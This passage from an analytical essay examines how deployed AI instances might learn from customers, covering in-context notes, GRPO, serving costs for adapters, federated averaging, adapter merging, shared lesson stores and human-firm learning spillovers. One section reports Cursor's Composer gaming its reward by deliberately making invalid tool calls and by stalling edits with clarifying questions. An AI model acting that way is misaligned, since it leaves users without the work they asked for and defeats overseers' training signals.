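Context accounted for most of the improvement. Adding GRPO raised the average by only 2.2 points, which is small given the variation between runs, and did slightly worse than context alone on the file tasks. However, it raised the average under all four context methods tested, by as much as 6.3 points.

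The agents' behaviour suggests why the combination can help. Agents with past attempts in their context spent less time looking up things they had already found, but they also skipped checks that the new task required. When splitting a $119 electricity bill among four people, an agent with only past attempts to guide it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent also trained with GRPO worked out the correct share of $29.75 and verified its requests before finishing. With both kinds of learning, all 16 attempts at this task succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

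These results seem to contradict those of Fallah and colleagues, who found that examples in context were useless and SDPO was excellent. When Mirtaheri and colleagues used SDPO alone, the average success rate fell slightly, to 27.1%. The difference is probably due largely to what the models had to learn. An agent repairing a software library needs to know where things are, which it can learn from a record of earlier work. The model under attack already had its rules in context and needed a stronger habit of following them. Patel's saxophone argument may be right about such habits, but much of what a new employee learns is where to find things and how the local systems work, which can be written down.

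GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, which is impractical for some work. Mirtaheri and colleagues let the agent make 16 attempts at once, each in a fresh copy of the environment. A software company can often arrange this, because it can copy its code and run automatic tests. But a sales team can't negotiate with the same client 16 times. For such work, the company would have to build a realistic simulation or use a method that can learn from one attempt.

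### The cost of running private weights

Even if a provider could train private weights for each customer without forgetting, it would still have to run them. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. It can use one reading for many pieces of text at once, but only if they use the same weights.

In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture on Patel's podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope derives the threshold of about 2,400 simultaneous sequences that Patel uses for DeepSeek V3. Let $B$ be the number of sequences, $N_{total}$ the number of weights in the model and $N_{active}$ the number that the model uses for any one token. If the hardware can do $C$ multiplications and read $R$ weights per second, then

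$$t_{compute} = \frac{B \cdot N_{active}}{C} \qquad t_{read} = \frac{N_{total}}{R}$$

The hardware computes and reads at the same time, so the slower process sets the pace. The two take equally long when

$$B = \frac{C}{R} \cdot \frac{N_{total}}{N_{active}}$$

On most current chips, $C/R$ is about 300. DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. Pope takes the ratio of total to active weights as 8, which makes the threshold 300 × 8, or 2,400. But he also says the model has about 700 billion weights, 37 billion of them active. Those figures make the ratio about 19 and the threshold nearly 5,700, so Patel's number may well be too low.

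Below the threshold, the chip spends most of its time reading weights. Processing one sequence takes about as long as processing 2,400 together, so by this formula each of its tokens costs 2,400 times as much. The real penalty is smaller, because the chip also has to read each conversation's own context, and sharing doesn't reduce the time that takes. Pope says running without sharing can be a thousand times worse, which is consistent with Patel's estimate of a hundredfold or more.

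By the same formula, someone who kept 24 agents busy would still pay about 100 times the efficient price. A firm with 300 employees could reach the threshold if each of them had eight agents working at the same time. The firm would also need steady demand, because the chips cost money even when they are idle, such as at night.

Adapters avoid most of this overhead because $h = Wx + BAx$ lets the server compute $Wx$ for many customers in one batch, then add each customer's own $BAx$. Kliukovkin (2026) surveyed 62 systems for running many variants of one model in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* According to the survey, a provider can merge an adapter into the base weights, which adds no work per token but requires a dedicated copy of the full model, or keep it separate, which adds slightly more work per token but lets customers share the base model. An early system, *S-LoRA*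 (2023), could serve thousands of separate adapters from a single graphics chip with little overhead.

Sparse models make this harder because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, and an adapter may need separate additions for each one. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of adapters with a rank of 64. An adapter takes up 0.21 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B, a 16-gigabyte model, and 6.18 gigabytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 60-gigabyte sparse model with 128 experts. A hundred gigabytes of chip memory can hold 474 of the Llama adapters but only 16 of the Qwen ones.

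If a customer's adapter isn't in the chip's memory when a request arrives, the request has to wait. Chen and colleagues tested this with 256 adapters on Mixtral 8x7B, another sparse model. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token. Their proposed system, which keeps the adapters on separate chips, handled about three times as many requests on average within the same time limits.

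It is still unclear how well any of this would work for a whole fleet. Of the 47 systems for which Kliukovkin could find a number, half used 20 adapters or fewer in their main experiment, and only ten reported any test with 1,000 or more. A provider with 100,000 small customers would need 100,000 adapters to give each customer one. It could give them all notes much sooner, because every customer's notes can work with the same unchanged weights.

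## How lessons from many customers are merged into one model

When an insurer changes its billing codes, 300 hospitals whose AI instances learn separately may each have to discover the change through rejected claims. If the provider pooled what the instances learn, one hospital's rejected claims could be enough to teach all 300 instances about the change. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that digital copies can share knowledge in this way far better than people can.

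### Hinton's bandwidth argument

People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that seeing the strength of every connection in someone else's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons work and connect slightly differently. A teacher has to produce sentences, and a student has to work out how to change so that they would have said the same thing. In another interview, Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls this "a very inefficient way of communicating knowledge".

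Copies of a digital network can combine what they learn because the same weights produce the same behaviour on different computers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) wrote that thousands of identical agents can study different datasets and then average their weight changes. In his view, this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

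Hinton compares how fast people and copies of a model can share information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, and people exchange at best about 10 bits a second. Two copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits a second, which is at least 100 billion times as fast. Hinton said "billions" in the interview, and the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave the same month, has "millions", so he probably means it only as a rough comparison.

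The comparison also measures how much the channel can carry, not how much anyone has learned. Suppose a firm corrects its instance 40 times in a month. Written as 40 sentences, the corrections come to about 4,000 bits by Hinton's measure. Training on them might change a trillion weights, but the changes would contain no more information about the firm than the corrections did. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) makes this point when discussing privacy. Sharing weights should therefore help most when the copies have a huge amount of experience, or when their lessons, unlike a new billing code, are hard to put into words.

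Hinton's argument also assumes, as he says in the Sana Labs interview, that the copies start with the same weights and each does "a tiny bit of learning" before they share. If each copy takes only one small training step, averaging the steps (and counting copies with more data more heavily) gives exactly the same result as one step on all the data together. Developers already train large models this way across many chips. Customers' instances, however, might work for weeks on different jobs before anyone combines what they have learned.

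### Retraining one model on everyone's sessions

Instead of averaging, a provider can collect records of its customers' sessions and train a single central copy of the model on them. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way and has published an unusually detailed account of the method. It first used the method on Tab, its feature for completing code as a programmer types. Like other developers, Cursor also trains models in simulated coding environments. But live sessions involve real users, and Jackson and colleagues explain that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

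In each five-hour cycle, software on the customer's side records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into reward signals for retraining the model. Before each release, it runs tests that include its own CursorBench.

The speed keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Training on old sessions would partly correct the habits of a model that nobody uses any more, and Jackson and colleagues expect it would also make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that had stopped being useful. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of sessions to see progress. A firm with a dozen programmers probably couldn't run the same loop on its own work.

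In tests that compared versions on live users, the updates to Composer 1.5 had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor does not give the starting rates or the number of cycles behind these changes, so it is unclear how much one cycle achieves. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from pooling and how much from extra training, because that would require a comparison with copies that learn alone.

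Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. It works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would then not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

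The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and write the code. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

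Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this sort of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That seems too optimistic in the case of the clarifying questions. Users could see each question, yet their reactions did not correct the habit, and Cursor's staff had to find it in the statistics. Because all customers use the same weights, a habit like this reaches all of them with the next release.

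Central retraining requires customers to share more than the other methods do, because the provider has to receive the sessions themselves, but it handles some conflicts between customers well. Suppose programmers at one company keep long explanatory comments in their code and programmers at another delete them. The model can learn both styles if the surrounding code shows which one applies. Otherwise, it will tend towards the style that earns more reward overall, and large customers will supply most of that reward.

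The method also depends on quick feedback. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will be judging finished work. In some fields the delay is much longer. If an insurer rejects a claim three weeks after an AI prepared it, a provider releasing models at Cursor's pace would have released about 100 newer versions by then.

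### Federated averaging

Many customers won't send their sessions to a provider. McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, faced a similar problem with phones, which hold messages and photos that would be useful for training but that people want to keep private. Their answer was to send the model to the data. In each round, a server picks some of the phones at random and sends them the current weights, $w_t$. Phone $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples and sends back the new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which phones with more examples count for more:

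$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples on the phones that took part.

Suppose three hospitals use this method, and one of the model's weights starts at 2.0. Hospital A has 600 examples, and its training moves the weight to 2.4. Hospital B has 300 and ends at 1.9, while Hospital C has 100 and ends at 3.0. The new shared value is

$$0.6 \times 2.4 + 0.3 \times 1.9 + 0.1 \times 3.0 = 2.31$$

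The server does the same for every other weight and sends the result back to all three. In a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton calls this kind of averaging "very democratic", but the result may not suit a minority. Hospital B's data indicated a slightly lower weight, but the weight went up. Hospital C got less than a third of the change its data indicated. That is a good outcome if C's result was mostly noise from a small sample. But if C is a children's hospital and the larger change is right for children, averaging has weakened a correct lesson.

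Letting each participant train for longer between rounds can greatly reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues tested this by spreading images of handwritten digits evenly over 100 simulated devices. The model needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one training step per round, but only 18 with many steps. When most devices had images of only two digits, the best setting reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 173, but several other settings were slower than taking one step per round.

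In another experiment, uneven data made the saving bigger. When each device held the lines of one Shakespeare character, a small language model needed 41 rounds instead of 3,906, a bigger saving than when the researchers shuffled the lines evenly. They suspected that characters with many lines made long local training especially valuable. Both networks had fewer than two million weights, so the exact savings may not carry over to modern language models.

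Federated averaging fails if the copies don't start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average of the two networks was very poor when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did better on the full set of images than either network did alone. Two networks can learn the same skill but arrange it differently. For example, a unit that detects loops in one network may be in the same position as a unit that detects vertical strokes in the other, and averaging those two units produces nothing useful. Yudkowsky expected a similar problem between AIs that had formed their own concepts.

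Starting the copies from the same point helps only for a while, because they drift apart as they train. In the Shakespeare experiment, very long local training between rounds could make the shared model stop improving or get worse. McMahan and colleagues suggested shortening the local training in the later stages.

Each customer needs enough computing power to train its copy, or a separate account in which the provider can train it. The customer keeps its records but has to send weight changes, which can reveal what the records contain. In a very simple model with separate weights for each word, the changes show exactly which words a person has typed. Adding together many people's changes to a large network makes this harder to exploit, though attacks are still possible. The server also has to average in whatever a customer sends, including deliberately corrupted changes.

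### Averaging adapters that customers trained separately

A provider whose customers already have their own adapters could try to merge them in one go, after weeks or months of separate training. It would need only the adapter files. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and adapter $i$ changes them by $\Delta_i$, the simplest merged model is

$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + ... + \Delta_n)$$

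Even this can go wrong. A LoRA adapter's change is the product of its two thin matrices, $\Delta_i = B_iA_i$. An engineer might be tempted to average the $B$s, average the $A$s and multiply the results. As *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows in an appendix, that gives a different answer. For two adapters, it works out as

$$\frac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

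The last two terms mix parts that never trained together. For example, suppose $B_1$ and $A_1$ are both 1, while $B_2$ and $A_2$ are both −1. Each adapter makes the same change, +1, but averaging the parts separately gives 0 and erases a lesson both customers had learned. The provider has to multiply each pair first and then average the products.

Averaging also dilutes lessons that only one customer has learned. In a merger of 50 adapters, such a lesson keeps a fiftieth of its strength. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this, but can damage what the base model could already do. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested this in *Audit Before You Merge* with four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The adapters were for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine.

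| How the four adapters were combined | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Added at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Added at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% |

TIES settles conflicts between adapters by dropping each adapter's smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeping only the changes in the better-supported direction. If three customers' adapters changed a weight by +0.4, −0.1 and +1.0, TIES would discard the −0.1 and average the other two, so the merged model would keep nothing of the second customer's change to that weight.

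Half strength and TIES prevented the loss in mathematics and much of the loss in programming. But none of the four adapters Aharon and colleagues used improved the mathematics score on its own, so the experiment was a better test of whether merging causes damage than of whether it can combine useful skills.

Aharon and colleagues also found that many public adapters don't match the model their users want to merge them into. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Including it increased the drop in the mathematics score from about 9 points to nearly 22. A provider can keep better records than a public website, but its customers' old adapters would still not match each new base model.

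Drift is a bigger problem here than in federated averaging, because nothing brings the copies back together while they train. According to *Model Merging* (2026), an adapter's earliest changes are a good guide to what would help the shared model, since every copy calculates them from nearly the same weights. Each copy calculates its later changes from weights it has already altered, so those changes fit that copy better than the others. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that specialised models merge less well if they train for too long, and that a simple merging method applied to briefly trained models could beat TIES applied to models that had trained for longer.

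More recent results are less discouraging. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026, *Are we Merging the Right Models?*) trained adapters for five kinds of task on Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights, stopping at various points up to five times the training length that was best for each adapter alone. At five times, simple averages had lost 14 to 23 percentage points. But TIES gave its best results when the adapters had trained for longer than was best individually, probably because it removes much of the noise that overtraining adds. The researchers also blended pairs of adapters in different proportions. The mixtures were worse than the originals by a margin that grew with training but stayed moderate, so the copies had not drifted too far apart to merge.

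Only one of the five adapters taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so the merged model's refusal rate is a useful test of whether merging dilutes what a single adapter learned. In the largest model, that rate never exceeded 25.5% with simple averaging but reached 68.5% with TIES. A provider that merged its customers' adapters by simple averaging could lose an important lesson because only one adapter contained it.

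A better method may still not be enough if the tasks are incompatible. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 groups of eight adapters picked at random from a public collection for Mistral 7B. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance. In a separate experiment, averaging eight versions of Qwen2.5 7B cut accuracy on one language test from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the test's two possible answers.

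The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Surprisingly, changes in opposite directions, which TIES is supposed to resolve, hardly predicted which merges would fail. Differences in how the specialised models represented information internally predicted failure much better. This is consistent with the gains Kozodoi and colleagues found with TIES, because TIES can remove noise without making two incompatible ways of processing a sentence compatible.

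*Can LoRA Fusion Support Cross-Domain Tasks in Cloud-Edge Collaboration?* (2026) reports that existing methods for combining adapters from different fields do badly on tasks that draw on more than one field, and it attributes this to the same kind of conflict. This is a difficulty for Patel's picture of a single AI that has learned every job, because much of that AI's advantage over a collection of specialists would come from work that crosses fields.

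### A shared store of written lessons

Customers' instances can also share what they learn as text, which avoids averaging weights and works even between different models. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. After each task, an agent writes down a strategy that worked or, if the agent failed, a strategy to avoid or a check to make next time. It keeps a detailed version for itself and puts another in a shared store, leaving out the original task, the final answer and the full record of its steps.

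The system then checks whether the lesson is new. It turns the lesson's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and looks for similar lessons from other agents. If it finds none, it adds the lesson as a new entry. If it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new lesson with the closest match only when that match is clearly closer than the next one. Otherwise it keeps the lesson separate, because two overlapping entries do less harm than a bad merge.

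When an agent starts another task, it compares the task locally with the shared embeddings. It sends back only the identifiers and similarity scores of the matching entries, so the task itself stays private. The system then picks related lessons, taking into account how well other agents did when they used them.

An agent's own results gradually replace this outside evidence. Let $s$ be a lesson's average score among the other agents, $n$ the number of times this agent has used it and $z$ the total score from those uses. The lesson's combined score is

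$$\frac{z + \kappa s}{n + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the outside evidence counts. Suppose $s$ is 0.8 and $\kappa$ is 5. Before the agent has tried the lesson, its score is 0.8. If the agent then uses it five times and succeeds once, the score falls to (1 + 4) / 10, or 0.5. A lesson that works for most customers can therefore lose its influence at the one where it fails, without disappearing for everyone else. Averaged weights don't allow this, because every customer receives the same ones.

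Contradictory lessons can still be merged by mistake. "Record an invoice when it is issued" and "record an invoice when it is paid" are each correct for some firms, but they are worded so similarly that a system comparing embeddings might merge them. Each lesson needs to include the condition that makes it true, such as the firm's accounting method, but the agent that wrote it may leave this out if it has never seen a firm that does things differently.

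Customers have to let some text leave their accounts, and that text could still do harm after the original task is removed. For example, a law firm's rule for handling a particular kind of merger could reveal what its clients are planning. The store also needs a good way to select lessons as it grows. Li and colleagues allowed an agent at most ten lessons per task in two of their tests, and with 100,000 contributing customers, almost everything in the store would be irrelevant to any given job. An agent would also struggle to put into words what Composer learns from billions of tokens of programmers' reactions.

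## How much merging adds to learning alone: the measurements

Merging customers' lessons adds work and risk for a provider, so the provider needs to know how much better the merged version is than instances that learn alone. It can find out by running both on the same tasks. Cursor's published figures don't include this comparison, but three studies from 2026 come close to it.

An instance can improve by learning what its customer wants, such as an aisle seat or variable names in capitals, or by getting better at the work itself, such as navigating an unfamiliar booking site. Other customers' experience should help mainly with the work, since their preferences are likely to be useless or even harmful.

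### Adding other users' experience to an instance's own memory

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested a memory system called ShareMem that stores preferences separately from procedures. Each user's agent has a private list of preferences and a private store of reusable procedures. A language model also turns new procedures into entries for a shared store that every user's agent can read. Its instructions are to leave out the contributor's preferences and note which preference to look up. For example, an entry might include a step to check the user's rule for naming variables, without giving anyone's rule. An agent reads at most five procedures per task from the two stores combined, so sharing widens its choice without adding to the amount it reads.

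The researchers used three tests. In the first, agents had to pick the right button or field, and the right action, at each step of a task on recorded pages from real websites. The second had agents order deliveries, arrange visits to local businesses and book travel for 56 users whose preferences changed over time. The third checked whether an agent's code followed rules that the user had given in earlier sessions. These are the scores, out of 100, for Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model:

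| Test | No memory | User's preferences only | User's preferences and experience | The same plus shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 36.9 | (no preferences in this test) | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| Personalised tasks | 7.0 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 29.1 |
| Coding rules | 2.6 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 |

On the personalised tasks, all of an agent's gain from its own user's memory came from knowing that user's preferences. On the coding test, about 90% of the gain did. No other customer could have supplied this knowledge, and a provider would lose it by merging everything into one model and keeping nothing for the individual user.

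Sharing then added 2.2 points on the personalised tasks (10% of the total improvement over having no memory), 2.9 on coding (4%) and 4.1 on the web test (40%). It raised the average score on every test for all four models that Hu and colleagues tried, though one model gained only 0.2 points on coding.

The web test left out the most useful private experience, so its result needs some care. The researchers gave all the training examples for a website to one user and the test tasks for that site to another. An agent that learned alone therefore had examples only from other sites, while the shared store had examples from the site being tested. This is a fair model of a customer's first week with a new supplier's website, but a poor model of the hundredth week, when the customer's agent would have its own experience of the site.

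Hu and colleagues also divided the same examples among the users in other ways. The gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when an agent's own user had experience of the right site for about half the test tasks, and to −0.1 when the user had it for 99% of them. So other users' experience helped only where it filled gaps in what an agent knew. A new or small customer would gain the most from pooling, while a large company that has already met most of what comes up in its work would gain little.

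The quality of the experience mattered just as much. The stored examples came from human demonstrations, which are reliable, and sharing them added 4.7 points in a further experiment. When the researchers replaced them with agents' own attempts, including unsuccessful ones, agents scored 40.7 with shared experience and 40.4 without it, so sharing added only 0.3 points.

Filtering the attempts can recover some of the gain from sharing. In another version of the experiment, agents began with empty stores and saved only attempts that passed a threshold. Sharing added 0.7 points when an attempt had to get half its steps right, and 2.8 points when it had to get 90% right. The stricter filter saved so few of each user's own attempts that other users' successes became valuable. But the filter relied on the benchmark's answer key, and a provider usually has nothing as good for judging real work.

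Some of what the shared store supplied may not have required data from other customers. In the coding test, adding private and shared experience to preferences raised the score by 9.5 points if the agent could look up more of its user's rules while working, but by only 1.4 points if it couldn't. The lessons apparently helped agents consult their own user's rules at the right moment. The system also kept combining overlapping entries, and for one group of 20 users the shared store ended up with a single entry. A provider could probably have written a lesson general enough to serve 20 users, or trained it into the base model, without reading anyone's sessions.

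Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences, labeled by user, with instructions not to copy them. This lowered the average score for every model on both tests that involved preferences. Gemma 4-26B fell from 57.6 to 50.1 on the coding test, below its score with its own user's preferences and no experience. Agents sometimes applied another user's rule despite the label.

### Training one adapter on several users' puzzles

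Knowing how a particular website works is useful only on that website. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether learning from several users makes a model better at tasks that none of them has met. It used ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The puzzles require no professional knowledge and don't depend on anyone's preferences, so a gain on new ones is a gain in general skill.

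The model can ask for up to eight worked examples of a puzzle's rule and can give up to eight wrong answers. Each costs one point, and failing to solve the puzzle costs the full 16. A user's stream contains 200 puzzles built from 25 rules. The researchers then freeze the model and give it 100 puzzles with rules it has never seen. If $U_0$ is the share of the budget that the model spends with its learning wiped, and $U$ is what it spends with its learning intact, the saving is

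$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, used 84.7% of the budget with its learning wiped. After training on one user's puzzles, it used 60.4%, about 29% less. It also solved 49% of the new puzzles, up from 19%.

In runs with two or four users, each user had 25 rules of their own, and a single adapter learned from everyone's games. The table's last column gives the savings when Lenton and colleagues later trained a fresh adapter on all of a run's data at once.

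| Users | Rules | Training examples | Saved on new puzzles, learning during the stream | Saved on new puzzles, retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 19,000 | 0.29 | about 0.28 |
| 2 | 50 | 47,000 | 0.40 | about 0.38 |
| 4 | 100 | 98,000 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

In the retraining, which used a better procedure, going from one user's experience to two users' added about 0.10, and going from two to four added about 0.08. During the stream, four users' experience had appeared no better than two's, mostly because of a fault in the original training procedure. It stopped each round of training after a fixed number of steps without improvement, and with four users those steps covered a much smaller part of the data.

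These gains are clear, but they don't isolate the effect of merging. Four users supplied five times as many training examples as one, and a single user who worked through 800 varied puzzles might have taught the model just as much. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that variety and quantity grew together. They do have some evidence that training on one user's data stops helping after a while, since only 25 of 177 training rounds improved the adapter with one user, compared with about a third with four. They also trained a solo adapter on puzzles from only one of the four users, so the comparison depends partly on how instructive that user's 25 rules were.

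The method also needed a stronger model as a teacher. Whenever Qwen had to make a move, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote what it would have done in the same position, and the adapter learned to imitate those replies. The teacher also had expert advice on how to play that Qwen never saw. When the researchers tried to train Qwen on its own wins and losses, it stopped improving after a few early successes. The users' puzzles gave Qwen situations to practise on, but most of the skill came from the teacher. A provider with a stronger model and varied practice tasks could do much the same without users. It would need customers mainly for kinds of work it can't simulate.

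Part of the improvement came from Qwen learning to use the agent software it played through, which it was bad at operating before training. Without training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles through that software and 31 in a plain exchange of questions and answers. Training also taught it to solve puzzles, and its final score of about 49 is well above both earlier scores.

Written notes barely helped with new puzzles. Qwen saved nothing measurable with its own notes, or with notes that GLM had written after playing the whole stream. GLM saved about 0.08 with its own notes. Lenton and colleagues also built a library that stored a working program for each rule. With four users' programs in it, the library halved what Qwen spent on new puzzles with familiar rules but saved nothing on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Similarly, the bank agents that Tablan and colleagues tested had improved in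 situations they had already met and hardly at all in others. In Hu and colleagues' web test, by contrast, agents gained 6 points from notes about other websites. This may be because websites resemble one another much more than these puzzles do.

Merging did not noticeably reduce what each user had gained. On fresh puzzles with familiar rules, the saving was 0.57 with one user and 0.51 with four, but it was 0.59 when the researchers retrained the four-user adapter. The puzzles were an easy case for merging, because each had a label identifying its rule and no user's rule contradicted another's.

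### Merging agents that experts had trained separately

Experts do contradict one another. For *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people to work with an agent on 20 tasks each. Half were doctoral students who wrote abstracts for computer-science papers, and the other half had experience in data analysis and made charts. They could message the agent and edit its plan and output. A language model turned each person's corrections into a list of criteria, and the researchers scored the agent's unaided first draft against that list.

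A criterion counted as shared if more than 60% of the other experts' lists for the same task covered it, and as personal otherwise. About 68% of the criteria for abstracts and 71% of those for charts were shared. A typical shared criterion was that claims should rest on specific numbers. One personal criterion was a preference for enumerated points, which another expert avoided.

More than two thirds of what one expert asks for would also suit most of the others, but each expert already knows these shared standards, so an agent can learn them from one person. Merging may therefore add less than these proportions suggest. Wang and colleagues found that agents with a single teacher improved on both kinds of criterion. They then tried three ways of combining what several experts had taught: having a language model merge the written notes, training a single new adapter on everyone's data, and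 averaging the separate adapters. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with an agent that had learned nothing.

| Agent | Abstracts: shared criteria | Abstracts: personal criteria | Charts: shared criteria | Charts: personal criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, notes | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +19.6 |
| One expert, adapter | +1.9 | +9.4 | +8.8 | +13.8 |
| Several experts, merged notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −0.5 |
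| Several experts, one adapter trained on all data | −4.7 | +3.5 | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Several experts, averaged adapters | 0.0 | +3.2 | +3.6 | +1.8 |

The merged agents did worse than the single-expert agents in every column, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. The researchers tested the merged agents on new tasks, while the single-expert figures appear to come from the 20 tasks each expert worked on. The merged agents also learned from sessions in which people kept correcting the same untrained agent, and such corrections usually teach an agent less than feedback on its current mistakes.

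A fairer comparison uses only the 30 new tasks in each field and counts both kinds of criterion. On that basis, single-expert agents gained between 2.2 and 5.0 points, while merged agents ranged from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 3.3. The different sessions still complicate the comparison, and each merger combined only about five people, so a difference of a point or two could be noise.

Two of the three merging methods made the agent worse on the shared criteria for abstracts, which is surprising because the experts agreed there and merging should have been easiest. The untrained agent was already good at writing abstracts, so it had more room to get worse than to improve. Averaging avoided the loss, perhaps because it weakens each expert's mistakes along with what the expert learned. All three methods helped with charts, where the untrained agent was weaker.

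None of these tests covered the combination a provider would most likely want, in which an agent gets the merged lessons and then also learns from its own expert. ShareMem works that way and produced gains on all three of its tests. Merging seems much safer as an addition to learning alone than as a replacement for it.

### How far experience spreads between human firms

Economists have measured a similar effect in companies, which also get better with practice and sometimes learn from one another. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 makers of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Early in the life of a new chip, a factory may throw away as much as 90% of what it makes, and it reduces the waste by adjusting the process between production runs. On average, a firm's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled.

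To see whose experience counted, Irwin and Klenow estimated how much a firm learned from chips that other firms had made. In simplified form, their result is

$$E = Q_{own} + 0.3 \times Q_{others}$$

where $E$ is the firm's effective experience and each $Q$ is the total number of chips made so far. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a rival's making one. It made no clear difference whether the rival was in the same country.

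Suppose a firm has made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips. Its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million chips. By the 20% rule, its costs are about 34% lower than if it had learned only from its own production. If all experience had spread perfectly, its costs would be another 27% lower. A firm learned much less from a rival's chip than from one of its own, but rivals made so many more chips that it usually learned more from them in total.

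The same arithmetic could apply to AI instances. In the earlier example, 500 firms each correct their accounting agent 40 times a month. Even if another firm's correction is worth only a hundredth as much as a firm's own, the other 19,960 corrections are together worth about 200 of its own, five times what it supplies itself. But this assumes that each correction teaches something new. In Hu and colleagues' web test, other users' experience did not help agents that already knew the site, however much of it there was.

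Memory chips are also a favourable case for sharing because every firm was making nearly the same product, whereas two accounting firms can have quite different clients and software. Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They also couldn't tell how knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs, or firms may have traded information on purpose.

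Their results suggest that a lead in experience may not last. Firms moved to a new generation of chip every few years, and in five of the seven cases experience with the old generation helped little or not at all with the new one. Seven firms entered the market for 64K chips without having made the previous generation. A provider's pool of customer lessons could lose value in the same way when tax rules change or a popular program gets a new interface.

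Experience spread less among pizza stores. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores belonged to the same franchise but had ten different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores, but only those with the same owner. The knowledge faded quickly.

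An owner with several stores resembles a large customer whose staff all share one learning copy. Ownership was the boundary that mattered, even though all the stores worked for the same brand and presumably did much the same thing. Lessons from another owner's store may have been useful but never arrived, because the owners had no reason to pass them on. An AI provider could remove that obstacle by building the channel itself, so the human figures are better evidence of how much experience spreads without deliberate pooling than of how much pooling could achieve.

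### Whether the millionth instance still adds something

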